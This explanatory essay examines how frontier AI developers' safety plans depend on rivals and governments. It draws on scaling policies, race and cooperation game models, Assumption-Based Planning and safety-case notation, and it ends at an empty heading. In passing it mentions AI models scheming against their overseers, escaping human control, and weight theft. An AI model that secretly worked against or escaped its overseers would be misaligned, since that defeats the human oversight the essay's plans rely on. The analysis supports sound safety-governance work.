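# How an AI developer's safety plan should state its dependence on competitors and governments

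## Why a developer's safety plan depends on other actors

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest existing capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and most lists also include Meta and xAI. These companies accept that their products could one day do very serious harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control, and they have published rules for managing this risk.

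A safety framework is a published company policy that ties levels of AI capability to safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), when it was still called ARC Evals. The developer names a capability that its present protections could not handle, tests its models for it, and commits in advance to what it will do if the tests find it. In METR's first example, a model can walk a non-expert through making a biological weapon. The developer would then have to stop users from getting that help. It would also have to protect the model's weights from theft, because anyone who copies these numbers, which make up the trained model, can run it. If the developer could not stop users from getting the help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not protect the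 weights, it would have to stop building further models with that capability until its security improved.

Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards on deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

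### Where a framework ends and a plan begins

A safety plan covers more ground than a safety framework. It sets out how a developer will get from today's systems to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, without catastrophe. People often use the two terms interchangeably. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), for example, is an explainer that presents the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as safety plans.

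METR wrote in 2023 that, for AI that could automate AI research or bring about human extinction, adequate protection might require major advances in basic science, which could take a long and unpredictable time. A framework might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause. That commitment is complete as a rule for one company, but a safety plan also has to explain who else is building such systems during the pause and how the pause ends.

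In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, sketched what a plan has to cover. In his outline, the developer secures the weights of the first AI that can replace a top researcher and makes sure that this AI is not "scheming", or secretly working against its overseers. The developer then has the AI do safety research, perhaps completing a hundred years of human work in less than one, and uses the results to make the next system safe. Hobbhahn thought frameworks were a great step in the right direction but still too coarse to serve as such plans.

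A dependence is an action by a competitor or government that the plan needs to work and that the developer does not control. A promise to halt contains no dependence because the developer can keep it alone, but the claim that halting will prevent a catastrophe does contain one, because someone else may be building the same thing. If the developer publishes that claim without saying that others must also halt, the dependence is unstated.

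### Competitors, the home government and foreign states

The most familiar dependence is on competitors. The plan works if rival companies adopt similar safeguards or also slow down. METR warned from the start that frameworks could fail, or even increase risk, if cautious developers slowed while incautious ones went as fast as they could. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that if OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead. If it pauses for a month once a competitor's AI can do all the work of AI research, that competitor may get several months ahead.

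A plan may also depend on the developer's own government, which might have to regulate the industry, protect the company or take over the project. Hobbhahn's outline, for example, describes one or a few AGI projects, almost certainly in the United States, with meaningful protection from the US government and military against physical and cyber attack. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) A company can only request that protection. It matters greatly because, as Hobbhahn argued, nobody can guarantee that someone who steals the weights will use the safety methods that went with them.

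The plan needs foreign states either to stay behind or to agree to limits. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano, who supplied much of the thinking behind frameworks, considered a pause on large training runs in the West alone. He thought its effect on catastrophic risk was ambiguous. Without a matching pause on new computing hardware, others could later catch up faster with more chips, and development could move to laxer jurisdictions. Much depends on the lead, which is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, usually measured in months of progress. Suppose an American company has a six-month lead over the best foreign developer and means to spend four of those months on safety work. Its plan depends on the foreign developer really being six months behind and not stealing the weights in the meantime.

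The developer's influence over these actors is very uneven. It can match what a competitor does and lobby its own government, but it has hardly any way to reach a foreign state except through that government. One dependence therefore tends to lead to another. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which they said the world lacks. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Experts in Nolan's report said this was because no single company can credibly slow down on its own. A plan that needs restraint from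 a handful of American companies therefore also needs the US government to act and, if the common worry about China is right, the Chinese government to agree.

### Risk and promises relative to others

A safety plan also depends on other actors through the way the developer measures risk. Absolute risk is the chance that a developer's system causes catastrophe, whatever other systems exist. Marginal risk is how much the system adds to the risk already created by other developers' systems. For example, a hypothetical model has a 3 percent chance of enabling a disaster if it is the only one of its kind. A rival then releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If everyone with bad intentions would use the rival's model instead, the first model's marginal risk is close to zero, but its absolute risk is still 3 percent.

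*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies like to estimate marginal risk because catastrophes are too rare and context-dependent to provide good data for an absolute estimate, while comparisons remain possible. A baseline of human performance, the world of a few years ago or the company's own previous model stays the same when a rival cuts corners, but a baseline set by a competitor's current model shifts. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks that existed by October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some contain what amounts to an adjustment clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline would have trouble persuading a regulator to accept lower safety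 measures on the grounds that another airline had killed more people.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants progress towards smarter-than-human AI to stop, asks for the opposite approach. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), MIRI argues that a framework should estimate the total risk to society from a given approach and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits, and that almost none of the companies' public frameworks do this. The two demands are hard to reconcile in practice, because total risk matters most to the public but Williams and colleagues are probably right that it is what developers are least able to estimate. A developer that reports only marginal risk should still tell readers that its safety case depends on how badly its competitors behave.

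Promises divide along similar lines. A unilateral commitment is one that the developer says it will keep whatever others do. A conditional commitment takes effect only if named others do something specified. Google DeepMind came near to the second in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether organisations across the field adopted similar ones. It removed the sentence in September, as Williams and colleagues record. The sentence named no organisation and set no test for "similar", so an outsider could never have told whether the condition held. (Anthropic, in rewriting its policy in 2026, separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry must do.)

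A proper conditional commitment needs someone who can determine whether the others have done their part. One candidate is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who has almost as much ongoing access to a developer's systems and staff as an employee does.

### The demand for explicit assumptions

Developers acknowledged early that they could not make AI safe alone. OpenAI wrote in May 2023 that superintelligence would require "some degree of coordination among the leading development efforts", a line quoted in the collection *AI labs' statements on governance* (2023). Getting developers to state what they assumed about that coordination has taken longer, and most of the early requests were for something slightly different.

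In September 2023, METR allowed that a developer might in some scenarios keep scaling up its models because others' scaling posed unacceptable risks, once it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer should then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking this exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. This standard of candour is demanding, but it applies only after cooperation has failed.

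A month later the British government, preparing for its AI Safety Summit, asked leading companies to outline their policies in nine areas, which it listed in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The areas ranged from model evaluations to the labelling of AI-generated material, but none covered what a company expected of its rivals or of governments. Nate Soares of MIRI, who thought none of the companies' answers were adequate, pointed to this gap in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He asked governments to suppose that the tests start to trigger, the leading companies say they cannot safely go on, and small research groups are not far behind: "what then?" He thought governments should have a plan ready.

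Christiano thought that a durable, global and enforced pause would cut risk further than frameworks could, though he doubted that it was achievable. One commenter on his essay wanted every framework to include that judgement, so that people with influence over policy would know what the ideal was. Another objected that pressing people to endorse a policy that works in theory but that they consider impractical has hurt causes before. The first replied that saying "if this happened, it would solve the problem" is not an endorsement, and that a developer can say it alongside the policy it actually favours. This seems right, and it also applies to dependences. A developer can write "this plan works only if China agrees to limits" without predicting that China will agree.

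In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, expected that by the last stage governments and other important organisations would be so heavily invested that the company would hardly need to make major decisions on its own. A reader replied that judging the proposal would require a clear exit plan, with an argument that the situation at the exit is acceptable.

In a January 2025 post, Hobbhahn called on AGI companies to publish detailed plans, with secrets removed, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise them. He also said that a better version of his own plan would be more explicit about its assumptions on where the risk comes from, how much of it to expect and how much to invest in safety. He listed his assumptions about other actors (no war that derails the project, good enough international governance, no sabotage by foreign governments) but set them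 aside. A commenter on the post came closest to asking for a full statement of the plan's dependence on other actors. The commenter noted that the plan assumed governments would not react in time, which was reasonable but left out all the work that might make them react. The commenter suggested putting the assumption into the plan's name, as in a "short timelines plan assuming that governments do not get involved", and writing a second plan for the opposite case.

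Two research groups have since taken up parts of this. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, complained in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* that some plans describe what the world would do "if everyone were on the ball" while others are so practical that they dismiss international governance altogether. Its own plan is for a single responsible developer, a fictional company called Magma. *AI Governance at the Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), comes closer to a method. It identifies the assumptions behind five American governance proposals, partly by asking who is given each task and whether they can do it. Among developers, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026.

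### Can such a plan be credible?

Requiring developers to secure all the coordination their safety plans need would probably rule out every plan. If no company can credibly slow down alone, then any plan that might require slowing down depends on other actors, and developers who admit this would look worse than those who keep quiet. Still, a developer can make any plan succeed on paper by assuming that everyone else will cooperate. Soares's question about the small groups close behind is a good test of whether a plan does this.

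A developer can remove some dependences by planning for less cooperation. Hobbhahn, for example, outlined what a developer should do if nobody was willing to stop racing, though his outline still needed the US government and military to protect the project. For each dependence that remains, the developer can state a fallback, which is what it will do if the other party does not act. Whether that is enough depends on how likely the other party is to act, how soon anyone would notice if it did not, and whether the developer could still use the fallback by then.

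## When one developer's caution is enough and when it is not

A small calculation shows when a plan depends on others. Suppose a careless developer's system carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a cautious developer's system carries 2 percent. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that one system's failure doesn't change the chance of the other's. Two careless developers create a total risk of 19 percent, because the chance that neither system fails is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If one of them becomes cautious, the total falls to 11.8 percent (1 − 0.98 × 0.9). If both do, it falls to about 4 percent.

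The first developer's caution therefore lowers the total risk by 7.2 percentage points even if its rival changes nothing. But the developer cannot get the total below 10 percent alone, even with a perfectly safe system, because the rival's risk remains. So a plan that promises a total risk below 5 percent depends on the rival, while a plan that promises only to keep the developer's own risk at 2 percent does not.

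The example takes the rival's 10 percent as fixed. In a race, one developer's caution may depend on how cautious the others are, and economists and philosophers have modeled this.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains the best-known model. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Only the winner's precautions then affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

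A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, measures how much skill counts compared with skipping precautions. When µ is large, a team gains very little by skipping them.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its precautions by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is one race in n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster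 is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en.

There are separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting a few values into the three formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Weight of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
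| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams generally mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Knowledge of teams' capabilities also increases the risk. Teams without this knowledge all take the same precautions, while a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut them. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's precautions equal its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 takes precautions of only 0.3. In this version of the model, one developer's caution is enough if its lead is large, and it will be cautious without any promise from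 the others.

A team that insists on full precautions without such a lead does little to reduce the chance of disaster. In the first row of the table, neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and both choose precautions of 0.5. If one team switches to full precautions and the other does not react, the careful team wins only one race in eight, so the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

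The percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The model assumes that each team chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what the others do, and that the race ends when the first AI is built. Both assumptions matter a great deal for a plan that relies on conditional promises.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked when a company has reason to cooperate, meaning to maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety. The answer depends on four payoffs and on p, the probability the company assigns to its rival cooperating. The numbers below are invented, and the two games differ only in the order of the best two outcomes.

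| Outcome for the company | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 3 | 4 |
| It is careless, the rival is cautious | 4 | 3 |
| Both are careless | 2 | 2 |
| It is cautious, the rival is careless | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the company does better by being careless whether its rival is cautious (4 instead of 3) or careless (2 instead of 0). The same is true for the rival, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, but can each catch a hare alone. In this game, the company does better by being cautious if its rival is cautious (4 instead of 3), but it still does worse by being cautious alone (0 instead of 2). If p is the probability that the rival is cautious, caution is the better bet when 4p is greater than 3p + 2(1 − p), so the company must think its rival is more than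 two-thirds likely to be cautious.

A conditional commitment is most useful in a stag hunt. A company that says "we will slow down if you do" would want to keep that promise, because it prefers joint caution to taking advantage of a cautious rival. The rival can therefore believe it, and neither company has to go first and risk being cautious alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival has little reason to believe the same promise, because it knows that once it slows down, the company can raise its own payoff from 3 to 4 by breaking the promise. The promise becomes useful again only if a penalty, such as a fine, a lost government contract or quick retaliation, reduces the payoff from cheating by more than 1, which turns the game into a stag hunt.

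A developer may also benefit from caution even when its rival is careless. In that easy case, it should make a unilateral commitment. So someone drafting a plan needs to ask whether the developer would still want to be cautious if its rivals were careless and, if not, whether it would want to be cautious if they were cautious too.

Askell and colleagues note that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. They add that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. This is a serious problem for conditional pledges about the last stages before superintelligence, when a company that has been cheated may have no later chance to respond.

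Commentators on the 2026 debate have mostly described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Martin used the same term in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, explaining that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But the situation he describes sounds more like a stag hunt. In a true prisoner's dilemma, assurance would not help, because a company certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

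*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that states face a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate what the winner gets, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If that is right, the payoff for being careless is lower than the prisoner's dilemma assumes.

### Newer models of the race

Two recent models reach almost opposite conclusions about whether self-interest restrains developers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be. A catastrophe hurts winner and loser alike, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between going first and going second. This result seems to depend on the danger being about the same whoever goes first. If waiting makes the eventual system safer, the risk of catastrophe should be a reason to wait.

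*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between a frontrunner and a laggard. In its main case, a winner that raced avoids catastrophe with probability 0.85, while a winner that held back is certain to avoid it. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is close to zero, a player that races accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for a payoff hardly better than the loser's, so self-interest favours a moratorium. W plays much the same role as enmity in the 2013 model. In both models, the decision to race depends heavily on how bad a developer thinks it would be for somebody else to win.

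In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), instead of choosing only once. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed g. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

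The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value it actually has. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing by both firms is not an equilibrium, because a leader level with the safety threshold would profit by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows. Between the two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria, which looks like a stag hunt, although Fudenberg and Koh do not use the term.

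In one worked example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, which puts the two limits at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, so the case falls in the middle range. The leader can slow to the pace of safety research and let its rival catch up. If the rival is willing to keep to that pace once they are level, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. The loss is only 1.5 percent, but it is enough to stop a profit-maximising leader from slowing down. In this case, the leader's plan depends on what the rival will do after it catches up.

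Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. The seemingly contrary 2013 finding that knowledge is dangerous comes from a model in which teams choose once and can use what they know only to adjust their own precautions. Firms that can respond to each other can also use what they know to deter cheating, so the newer result is the relevant one for a developer writing a conditional commitment.

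Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a single lab's restraint achieves. Three equal labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When all three race, each spends 50 percent, and they go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that cut each lab's share to 0.06 percent would stretch this period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6 percent. If only one lab adopts that share, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

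Gan takes the 75 percent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the calibration as illustrative, so the absolute levels deserve little weight. The comparison between one lab and three is more informative, though it also depends on the assumptions about what the labs stand to win.

### Does a lone pause make the world less safe?

Developers and commentators often argue that a company should not pause alone, but their reasons differ. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that stopped by itself might throw away years of work and its lead without making anyone safer. According to Fudan University's summary, a 2026 Anthropic report made the milder claim that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. A third claim is that a lone pause would make the world less safe because the most careful company would drop out. In Gan's model,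 a lone pause lowers risk from 75 to 57 percent, which supports the milder claim and contradicts the other two.

The opening example provides a test of the third claim. If the cautious developer stops, the total risk is its rival's 10 percent. If it continues cautiously, the total risk is 11.8 percent. So stopping is worse only if it pushes the rival's risk above 11.8 percent.

The rival's risk does not have to be high for a pause to make things worse, and the threshold also depends on the pausing company's own risk. If the company's system carried a 0.1 percent risk, stopping would be worse once the rival's risk passed about 10.1 percent. If its system were as dangerous as the rival's, the rival's risk would have to pass 19 percent. A company that says its pause would backfire is therefore also making a claim about the safety of its own system, and readers need its risk estimate to judge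 the argument.

The rival's risk could rise if the rival speeds up. Rodriguez points out that a company which holds back can lose customers, investors and its best researchers to its competitors, which would help them move faster. It is less clear whether they would choose to. In Gan's model, when one company holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if the commercial prize is large compared with what each company is worth without it, and speed up if the prize is small. With three labs, the switch comes when the prize is three times that worth, which is also the value Gan assumes.

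Even a strong response from rivals would not reverse the result there. By Gan's figures, if both rivals ignored the pause, the risk would still fall to about 61 percent. If both went to the maximum of 95 percent research, the risk would be about 68 percent, still below 75. The main reason is that the pausing lab is as dangerous as the others, so its pause removes a lot of risk. A lab that was much safer than its rivals would remove much less risk by pausing, so the argument against pausing is stronger for such a lab.

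The rival might also become more careless, though the race models give little support for this because a company with fewer competitors has less reason to cut corners. In the 2013 model, when nobody's capability is known and µ and e are both 1, going from three equal teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 50 percent. A rival would need a reason outside the model to become more careless. For example, it might have been copying the cautious company's standards to protect its reputation and now feel free to drop them.

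The loss of the pausing company's safety research is a better reason to worry. Suppose the rival's risk is 10 percent only because it uses methods the cautious company publishes, and would be 13 percent without them. If the cautious company stopped everything, the total risk would rise from 11.8 to 13 percent. But a company can stop making its models more capable and continue its safety research, as labs do during a pause in Gan's model. It would then lose only the research that needs newer models than it already has. A developer that relies on this argument should say which research it would lose.

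Other effects of a pause would lower the rival's risk. Followers that copy the leader's methods, or train on its models' outputs, would slow down too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and says the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. How much Chinese developers copy is disputed, and the effect is weaker for a rival that is already level with the leader.

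A pause could also influence others. If a leading company gave up revenue because it thought its next system was too dangerous, that would be much stronger evidence of its fears than a public statement. Governments might act on it, and employees at other companies might press for a pause there too. None of the race models includes this effect, and nobody can say in advance how large it would be. It would probably be small if the company were already falling behind, since people would suspect it of presenting a setback as caution. In the example, a pause that led the rival to become cautious would bring the total down to 2 percent.

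The calculation does favour continuing if only the first system to be finished matters, as in the 2013 model, because the cautious company then protects the world whenever it wins. With even odds of winning, continuing gives a total risk of 6 percent, halfway between 2 and 10, while stopping gives 10. If caution slows the company so much that it wins only one time in eight, continuing still gives 9 percent. At those odds, the advantage disappears if competition makes the rival careless enough to raise its own risk above about 11.1 percent.

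Many people who argue against a lone pause seem to assume that once the cautious company has finished its system, a careless rival's system can no longer do much harm. For that to be true, either the cautious company's AI would have to prevent the harm, or a government would have to stop the rival from finishing or using its system. A developer that rejects pausing alone for this reason should state in its plan which of these it expects. If it expects a government to act, the plan should list that as another dependence.

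## Finding the dependences in a plan

Developers rarely list what they expect of rivals and governments, so anyone who drafts or assesses a safety plan usually has to find these expectations in the text. Military planners had a similar task at the end of the Cold War, when the assumptions behind years of plans suddenly looked doubtful. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND, an American research organisation, had developed for the US Army. The method is to take an existing plan and look for what could make it fail.

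### The five steps of Assumption-Based Planning

The planner first lists the plan's assumptions, meaning all the assertions about the future that the plan depends on. These include assertions nobody doubts, because people in an organisation can hold a judgement for so long that they take it for a fact.

A planner can find a plan's assumptions by asking, for each thing the organisation intends to do, what the world would have to be like for that to be the right choice. This works best on statements that reflect a real choice. From "We will stress offensive operations", a reader can infer something about the enemy an army expects, but "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is uninformative because no army would plan for the opposite. In an AI company's plan, "we are committed to safety" is just as uninformative, but a reader who sees "we will delay release for up to three months" can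 ask who else could release a similar model in that time.

Some assumptions are not stated in the plan. To show that a plan makes one of these, the planner has to collect the passages that rely on it, work out how the plan would suffer if it were false, and note that the plan has no provision for that case. Dewar and colleagues found 15 explicit and eight implicit assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine. Of the examples they printed, they thought only the implicit ones were arguably important. So a reader who copies a developer's own list of assumptions may well miss the most important ones.

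The second step is to pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force the organisation to change its plan significantly. (The 1993 report calls such assumptions "important"; "load-bearing" comes from Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*.) The Army expected to fight alongside allies, for example, but it would have fought in much the same way without them, so that assumption was not load-bearing. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers.

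When asked what could happen, people tend to predict what will happen. To prevent this, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 analysts and officers to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and having to guess the Army's new role. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, and their questions showed which changes they thought possible. The exercise would also suit a safety plan, with a sleep of perhaps three years. If a participant has to judge whether the plan worked and first wants to know what a rival or a government did, the plan probably depends on that rival or government.

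An assumption that a plan relies on is a dependence only if it is about what a competitor or government will do. For example, the assumption that researchers can detect a scheming model is a claim about science, so it is not a dependence.

A case in the 1993 report shows the remaining steps at Shell, whose plan depended on governments. The company was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field, which made sense if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended in part on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35 percent of the market. If relations with Moscow improved, the agreement might lapse, letting in cheap Soviet gas.

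The third step is to set signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption has become more or less likely to fail. Shell's planners identified several people who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and watched for their rise. A good signpost is hard to misread or fake. The planner should also decide who will watch for it.

The last two steps produce shaping actions, which are meant to influence whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it does. Dewar gives the example of someone who needs an unreliable car on Friday night. They could take it to a garage (shaping) or arrange to borrow a neighbour's car (hedging). Shell hedged by cutting the cost of the platform and by refusing to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had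 cost six months earlier.

No organisation can take every such action at once, so Dewar and colleagues add a test of timing. If the planner expects a warning early enough to act on, the action can wait for it. If no warning is likely, the action can wait only if the organisation could carry it out quickly after the assumption fails. Otherwise the organisation should consider starting now.

Iley and Bil, in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, criticise the method for having no step to review assumptions after planning ends. They also say it has no explicit step for identifying causes of failure, which seems a little harsh, since the second step includes listing the ways each assumption could fail. The lack of review is a bigger problem for AI companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and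 July 2026, and a list of dependences drawn from the first would have been out of date by July.

### How safety cases record another party's part

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Engineers often draw one as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) defines in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The diagram starts from a main claim, such as "System X is acceptably safe", divides it into smaller claims, and ends in evidence.

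Two of its symbols help identify dependences. Context defines the terms of a claim or the conditions in which the system will operate. Adelard describes an assumption as a supporting proposition that the argument itself does not support, which an author can use to mark a point that another party addresses. In *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, the UK Ministry of Defence suggests arguing that System A is safe given that System B is in a certain configuration. A developer could similarly write that stolen weights will not cause a catastrophe, given that a named state does not try to steal them.

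Large systems need a more elaborate method because several companies supply the parts. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, describes a British project that divided an aircraft's safety case into modules, each with an owner. If the argument for a claim is in another module, the author draws the claim as an "away goal" and names that module. A contract can also record which claim supports which, and under what conditions.

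In their example, the software applications on an aircraft are safe only if the computer they run on prevents unwanted communication between them. The owner of the computer's module can show this, but only for two sections of the computer's memory, p and q. The contract has to include that limit, or the applications' module will assume more protection than the computer's module has shown. Similarly, if a government agency agreed to help protect data centres in its own country, a developer that also stored its weights abroad could not treat them all as protected.

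Fenn and colleagues also warn against leaving such a claim "undeveloped", the notation's term for a claim without support. A reader then can't tell whether another party is responsible for the claim or its author hasn't worked out how to support it. An aircraft maker can ask a module's owner for the missing argument, but a frontier developer may find that the claim has no owner, for example because a foreign government has never agreed to take responsibility for it. So after finding a dependence, it is worth checking whether the other party knows about it and has accepted it.

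### A worked example: automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has a table that matches levels of AI capability with the company's own plans and its recommendations to the industry. The row on automated research covers AI that could replace large teams of top researchers or greatly speed up their work. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It will treat the threshold as met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to increase further.

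At that point, Anthropic recommends that a frontier developer make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by top-tier states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. This would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the second-highest of five levels in a RAND report on protecting model weights. The developer should defend against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies under the regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

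The security requirement therefore depends on who joins the regime. Suppose a developer has three rivals, and the government of the third has some of the world's best hackers. If the first two join, the developer has fewer potential thieves but still needs the same level of security, because the strongest attacker remains outside. If the third rival and its government then join, the requirement drops to whatever would stop the next strongest attacker, perhaps a criminal group. If that government later leaves, the requirement immediately rises again, and a developer that had prepared only for criminals could not upgrade its security that quickly.

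The SL4 figure itself seems to contain an unstated dependence. The highest level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions. In announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) quotes RAND's finding that SL5 is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community." RAND made this finding about SL5, not SL4. But if stopping a top-priority operation by the most capable states takes SL5, then SL4 is enough only if those states have joined the regime or do not make stealing the weights a top priority. Anthropic does not specify which it expects, although the word "roughly" leaves it some room.

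Written out, the recommendation has at least these dependences:

| Whose action | What the recommendation needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | They join a credible safety regime and keep to it | Companies under the regime need not guard against each other |
| Competitors | They protect equally capable models just as well | A thief needs to steal only one such model |
| Foreign states | They join the regime, or do not make stealing weights a top priority | The choice of SL4 |
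| The government's security agencies | They help protect the weights if SL4 is not enough | RAND's finding on SL5; the row does not mention these agencies |
| A regulator or independent body | It decides whether the regime is credible and whom it binds | The word "credible" |

The last entry has some support elsewhere in the policy. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers, and that independent auditors or standards bodies might be a substitute in the shorter term.

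The dependence on foreign states is clearly load-bearing, because if it fails, a developer needs a level of security that RAND did not think anyone could yet achieve. It is also vulnerable, since a government can change its intelligence priorities at any time. A known attempt by a state to steal weights would be an unreliable signpost, because the victim might never notice a successful theft. The timing test favours starting early, because the defences take a long time to build and a warning may not come.

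Anthropic's plan in the same row contains a suitable hedge, a set of "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. The company's work to persuade governments and other developers to adopt its recommendations is a shaping action, but in February it wrote that discussion of AI safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the US federal level.

### Where dependences hide

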